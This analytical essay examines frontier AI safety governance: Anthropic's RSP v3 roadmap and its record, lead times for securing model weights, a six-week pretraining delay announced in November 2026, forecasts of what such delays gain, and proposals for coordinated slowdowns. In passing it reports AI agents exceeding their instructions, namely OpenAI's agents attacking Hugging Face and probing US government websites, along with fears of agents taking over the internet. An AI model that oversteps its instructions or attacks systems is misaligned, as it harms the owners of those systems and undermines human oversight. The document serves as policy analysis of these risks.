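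- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, so Anthropic would decide for itself what to do. It made clear in an April revision that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and added in the July version that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

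Anthropic has also changed how it defines the threshold. In February, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. By July, it was either models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or a doubling in the pace of progress, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration seeming likely. Doubling means that a year brings as much progress as two years did before, so growth of 9x a year would become 81x.

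The July version also excludes a case in which AI does much of the research but other sources of progress slow down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. These changes may improve the definition, but a forecast date is hard to check if the threshold changes after the forecast.

### The roadmap and its record

In place of the old promise, the policy requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals. Anthropic calls them public goals on which it will grade itself, "not hard commitments". It must report changes and missed goals in its risk reports, which come out every three to six months. Anthropic also says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it.

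Anthropic closed seven goals between February and October 2026. The dates come from the roadmap and *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of the goals' original wording.

| Goal | Set | Original target | Outcome | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 Apr 2026 | Two under way by 2 Apr | None |
| Report on how data retention affects misuse detection | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 Apr 2026 | Finished 29 Mar | Anthropic decided against a follow-up goal |
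| List what a highly secure research environment needs, with rough costs and timelines | 2 Apr 2026 | 15 May 2026 | Finished 30 Sep | Target moved to 30 Sep |
| Build a prototype that ties a model's outputs to a specific set of weights | 2 Apr 2026 | 30 Sep 2026 | Finished 30 Sep | Renamed and broadened afterwards |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 Jul 2026 | Counted as met by 8 Jul | None |
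| Check training and model behaviour against Claude's constitution | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 Oct 2026 | Partly met, retired 19 Oct | Reworded in July |
| Make internal red-teaming at least as good as the bug bounty | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | Finished 6 Oct | None |

Five goals were still open at the October update:

- a proposal on giving outside evaluators deeper access, due on 15 December 2026
- automated investigations of attacks by users, due on 1 January 2027
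- central records of all critical AI development, with AI checking them for threats, due on 1 January 2027
- policy options for controlling the pace of AI development, due on 15 January 2027
- a broad security upgrade, due on 1 July 2027

The last of these matters most for weight security. Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of the improvements on a list. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platform, because it was building more of its own facilities. It has redacted parts of the public roadmap, so outsiders may find it hard to check whether it has met the goal.

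### What the record says about lead times

The red-teaming goal took 229 of the planned 316 days, or 72%. In February, Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would meet this goal, because the goal was a research problem. Anthropic had high confidence that it would thoroughly red-team its arguments that its models are aligned, but it did less of this than it intended. Two cases are too few to judge Anthropic's forecasting, but they suggest that research can finish early and routine work can fall short.

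The plan for a secure research environment, by contrast, took 181 days instead of 43. Anthropic postponed it to put the resources into the broad security upgrade, which it thought would improve safety more, so the delay doesn't necessarily mean the work was harder than expected. Postponing it was probably sensible, but it shows a weakness in the usual way of calculating lead time, which counts only the longest chain of dependent tasks. That method assumes separate teams can work on the other chains at the same time. If two projects need the same few security specialists, one has to wait.

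By the time Anthropic finished the plan, it had also built prototype environments to measure how much extreme security would slow its researchers. It had originally meant to simulate physical security too, but paid less attention to it. The prototypes are therefore better evidence of the slowdown in research than of how long a secure building would take to construct.

When Anthropic postponed the project in May, it said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. The SL5 Task Force's draft depends on such a network, so Anthropic's doubt supports planning for a lead time longer than two years. By October, Anthropic was more optimistic about one part of the problem and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". Running finished models in these environments is a smaller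 job than moving all its research into them.

Seven closed goals still provide little evidence about how long it takes to secure model weights. They produced reports, prototypes, policy proposals and a testing system, but no finished data centre or new kind of chip. Anthropic also judged its own results, and in several cases concluded it had "broadly" succeeded. The broad upgrade will be a better test of its forecasts, but the result is more than half a year away.

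### Whether a dated goal binds anyone

Anthropic expects to have met "most" of its roadmap goals by the time its models can automate research. Its examples do not include the broad security upgrade. If a model reached that threshold on 1 February 2027, Anthropic could run it for five months without the upgrade and still finish the upgrade on schedule.

The threshold may also be close. METR estimated in October that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, which is near the doubling in Anthropic's definition. But the estimate is uncertain, and the definition has further conditions.

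Critics see this as the main flaw in the policy. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change leaves "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one.

Other companies have the same problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's earlier policy scored highest, at 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance. The scores involve subjective judgement, and a new industry will naturally do badly against practices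 that others developed over decades.

Stelling and colleagues also warn that if companies measure their risk against competitors', they could all weaken their standards together. Version 3 is vulnerable to this because both of its remaining promises to delay depend on what competitors do. They also complain that outsiders often can't tell a sensible revision from a retreat, which Anthropic now addresses by logging and explaining each change to its goals.

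Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is strong when the pause would last for years and competitors would pull far ahead. In the five-month example, competitors' effective compute would grow about 2.8x, assuming growth of 12x a year. That is a real disadvantage, but a company near the front of the field could probably survive it and continue its safety research. Version 3 drops the general promise for short delays as well as long ones.

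The argument is also weaker for theft than for misuse. If Anthropic keeps training so that careless developers don't lead the field, one of them could still catch up by stealing its model. Every advance also gives thieves a better model to steal. A company that wants to stay ahead for safety's sake therefore has a particular reason to finish securing its weights first.

Still, a company that must stop when it misses a requirement has a strong incentive to rewrite the requirement. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before having to meet it. Public goals reduce that pressure, and they can get people working before any test shows a danger. Anthropic calls this a "forcing function" and wants the roadmap to work the same way.

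### Comparing the two dates

A developer could keep the dated goals and also state in its policy, in advance, what it will do if a capability is forecast to arrive before its safeguards. At each review, it would publish two forecasts for every threshold: an early date by which a model might reach it, and a late date by which the safeguards should be working. The rule would apply if the first date fell before the second.

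For work that has not begun, the company could wait until the next review only if

months until the early threshold date ≥ lead time + months until the next review + time to decide

This is the warning-margin rule expressed in months. If the safeguards take 20 months to build, reviews come every six months and a decision takes one month, the company has to start building unless the threshold is at least 27 months away. With yearly reviews, as in the European code, the minimum rises to 33 months.

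Once work is under way, the company can compare the dates directly. Suppose it expects a model to reach the threshold in 12 months but thinks it could happen in four. It expects the safeguards to be ready in six months but thinks they might take ten. The safeguards would then be ready six months before the threshold on the central forecasts, but six months after it on the cautious ones. To close that gap by slowing development alone, the company would have to cut growth to 40% of the pace assumed in the cautious forecast.

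A company's response could depend on the size of the gap. It could promise to cover a gap of a few months on its own by delaying training or restricting the model. If the gap were several years, it could publish the figure and seek a joint delay with its competitors or help from governments. This would take Anthropic's argument about competition seriously without using it to excuse a company from covering short gaps itself.

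The European code already requires threshold estimates and yearly reviews, and Anthropic separately publishes target dates and frequent risk reports. A regulator could require a safeguard date beside each threshold date, and Anthropic could compare the two dates in its reports.

The forecasts would often be wrong, as the jump in hacking ability in 2026 showed. A company that wants to continue training also has a motive to forecast that it will reach the threshold late and have safeguards ready early. It should therefore keep its definitions fixed between reviews, publish how its earlier forecasts turned out, and have an outsider estimate both dates.

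Anthropic's current rules may bring in an outside reviewer too late. They require an external review only if a risk report has significant redactions and covers a model that has already passed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review sooner.

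## Slowing development to gain time: Anthropic's delay of November 2026

A company whose safeguards will be a few months late can postpone training until they are ready. Anthropic withdrew its general promise to do this in February 2026, but on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a voluntary delay of at least six weeks. Six weeks is enough to finish some security work that is already well advanced. The delay gives slower work much less extra time, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. According to one forecast, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

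### What Anthropic postponed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced three measures:

- Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.
- It is holding back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It calls this an experiment.

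Anthropic delayed training mainly to gain time to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions). Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

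The words "at least" leave room for a longer delay. Anthropic decided that it needed a higher standard of alignment and security before training the next generation, so it should wait longer if it still falls short in January. But the paragraph announcing the delay, which StanislavKrym (2026) reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, includes no test for that standard, such as reaching a specified RAND level or completing the broad security upgrade due in July 2027. Without a test, outsiders will find it hard to tell in January whether Anthropic has met the standard or has resumed on schedule without meeting it.

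Two months earlier, Amodei (2026) had made the general argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower capability growth "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

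Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so he thinks even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. This argument is good for alignment research but weaker for weight security, because a company could have used extra time in 2023 to design a shielded building or negotiate chip features, however weak its models were.

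### How much lead time six weeks can add

A delay adds lead time only to the extent that capability growth stops. If growth continues at a fraction f of its normal pace during a delay of D months, the time gained is

D × (1 − f) months.

A complete stop of six weeks would gain about 1.4 months, or 1.6 points of margin on the Epoch index at 14 points a year. If growth continued at half its normal pace, the gain would be 0.7 months. The developer in the first worked example was 8 months short, so even the complete stop would leave it 6.6 months short.

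Six weeks is about 7% of the 20 months that ASL-3 took, 4% of the 36 months assumed earlier for SL5, and 2% of the five years that SecurityWeek reported. Obtaining the chips and specialists for SL4 would also take longer than six weeks.

The delay is more useful for work that is nearly finished. Judging by how long Anthropic's earlier projects took, it could plausibly use six weeks to:

- remove exceptions and bypasses from existing security controls
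- lower existing limits on outgoing data
- withdraw access to the weights from people who no longer need it
- retrain filters against newly discovered attacks, and test them

Even jobs of this size can overrun, as Anthropic's plan for a secure research environment did when it took 181 days instead of 43.

The extra staff may help, but six weeks of work by 100 people is only about 12 person-years, and people who usually train models need time to learn a new job. If they stay in safety work after January, the transfer could matter more than the delay, since it would speed up the safeguards and slow capability research.

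### Why a forecast found only two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, has a computer model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in this model. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate assumes that research and development continue during the six weeks. In the formula, a delay of two to three days out of 42 corresponds to progress at 93–95% of its normal pace.

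Part of the reason is that researchers keep finding better methods while a training run waits, and the run benefits from all of them when it starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this an "algorithmic overhang".

A rough calculation, separate from the AI Futures model, shows the size of the effect. Suppose a training run started in November would have taken 120 days, and the company's effective compute grows 12x a year. After a six-week delay the company has 1.33 times as much effective compute, so the same run takes 90 days and the model is 12 days late instead of 42. If only the algorithms improve, at 2.8x a year, the run takes 107 days and the model is 29 days late.

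The rest of the difference probably comes from work that does not need the new model. Anthropic can keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning and use them for research. Dangerous capabilities may also be several model generations away, and a late start for one generation has only a small effect on later ones.

The 14-day wait is shorter but has a larger effect in the AI Futures model because it applies to every new frontier model, repeatedly interrupting the process by which each one helps build the next. Amodei proposes that legislation require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same AI Futures model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

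| Measure | Milestone | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
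| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

Even the 60-day wait gains only about four months, a fifth of the time ASL-3 took. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two hoped for in the September essay.

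These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and for the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. Lifland also favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, and so has little reason to present Anthropic's smaller step favourably. Still, the main result doesn't depend on the details of the model. A company that postpones one training run while its researchers keep working gains much less time than the length of the postponement.

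For weight security, though, two or three days may understate the benefit, because thieves cannot steal a model that does not exist yet. If pretraining takes three to four months, starting on 1 January instead of 20 November means it finishes in April or at the start of May instead of in late February or March. Anthropic's broad security upgrade is due on 1 July. The delay therefore shortens the time the new weights exist without the full upgrade from about 3.4–4.3 months to two or three months. The reduction is somewhat smaller if better methods shorten the run.

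To close that gap completely, Anthropic would have to start in March or April, a delay of 14 to 19 weeks. Partly trained weights may be worth stealing too, so that delay is a minimum.

### The case for a short delay

A six-week delay is valuable if a safeguard needs five more weeks, but it achieves almost nothing at the start of a three-year building project. Anthropic's choice therefore makes most sense if it knows which security improvements it can finish by January.

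The two-week wait before internal use gives testers more time to find reckless behaviour than the 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview did, although the rule covers only capabilities research. Lifland also values the wait as practice for longer waits.

The delay may also influence other companies. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which job candidates choose a company for its responsible practices and competitors copy those practices. A delay could plausibly have this effect because it requires a sacrifice and is easy to understand. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic's decision caused this, but two leading companies can negotiate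 limits more easily if both want them.

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At 12x a year, a competitor's effective compute grows by about a third in that time. Anthropic falls behind by that much if its own progress stops for the full six weeks. If it loses only a few days of progress, it falls behind by much less, and the delay is weaker evidence that it will accept a large setback.

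Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining other models and moved the computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could give a better answer by reporting what the computers did during the six weeks and which security improvements Anthropic finished.

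Others think the approach is too timid. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might be left, in which case the waits would total only 84 days. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If that belief is wrong, a precedent for six-week delays could give people false confidence.

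### OpenAI's shelved model and its training pauses

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests.

OpenAI's decision to shelve its model protected the public from that model but did not in itself slow capability growth. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. Shelving the model also did not make its weights more secure, since they still existed. Anthropic's delay comes before its next model exists, when extra security can still be ready in time. However, Anthropic had to judge in advance what that model would need, while OpenAI acted on test results for an existing model.

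OpenAI separately paused training in the same week. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. It was the company's second halt in three months. During the first, which Heath (2026) described in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, OpenAI also moved resources to safety.

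OpenAI paused only after something had gone wrong, but it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Anthropic paused before an incident, but announced a date for resuming. It would be better to pause early and publish a condition for resuming.

### A slowdown as long as a security upgrade

Suppose a safeguard is forecast to need L more months, and a model is forecast to reach the capability threshold sooner, in M months at the normal pace. To have the safeguard ready in time, the developer would have to slow capability growth to an average of M/L of that pace, or stop it completely for L − M months.

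Suppose a model is two months away from being able to automate AI research, near the early end of Anthropic's forecast, and the necessary security takes 20 months. Growth would have to slow to a tenth of its normal pace, or stop for 18 months. If the security takes 36 months, the stop has to last 34. The extra year or two that Amodei wants would cover the 18-month stop but not the 34-month one. For each additional month the model is from automating AI research, the stop can be a month shorter.

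No company could be expected to stop alone for that long, and even a joint stop by US companies could outlast their lead over Chinese models, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6–12 months. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that a US slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms and models to steal. Better security for model weights would strengthen this effect. But Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China.

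The companies would also need a shared rule for when to slow down and when to resume. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, that would hold until developers reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A security upgrade could also serve as the milestone. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think limits on loss would help but prefer other measures, because loss is hard to compare between companies, doesn't reflect progress made after pretraining, and can be manipulated. For instance, a developer could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, and it would score badly at predicting ordinary text.

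Amodei would instead let governments block the training or use of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Lifland prefers caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research. The caps deal better with the overhang, since they limit research that would otherwise continue during a training delay. Amodei's approach ties the slowdown more directly to the safeguards, but someone has to judge whether they are good enough. It is easier to judge a specific upgrade that outside testers can attack than a general argument that a model is safe. A cap on research computing power that lasts until the upgrade passes its tests could combine the two approaches.

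It is less clear who would impose such a rule. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, especially when the proposal comes from the company winning the race. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown. It says that the world lacks these tools and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about domestic action and thinks the US government could already require US companies to slow down with little preparation.

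An international agreement would be harder. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. It would require extensive verification because neither side trusts the other. Some of the verification systems could take years to build, so they are another long-lead item. In September, President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".
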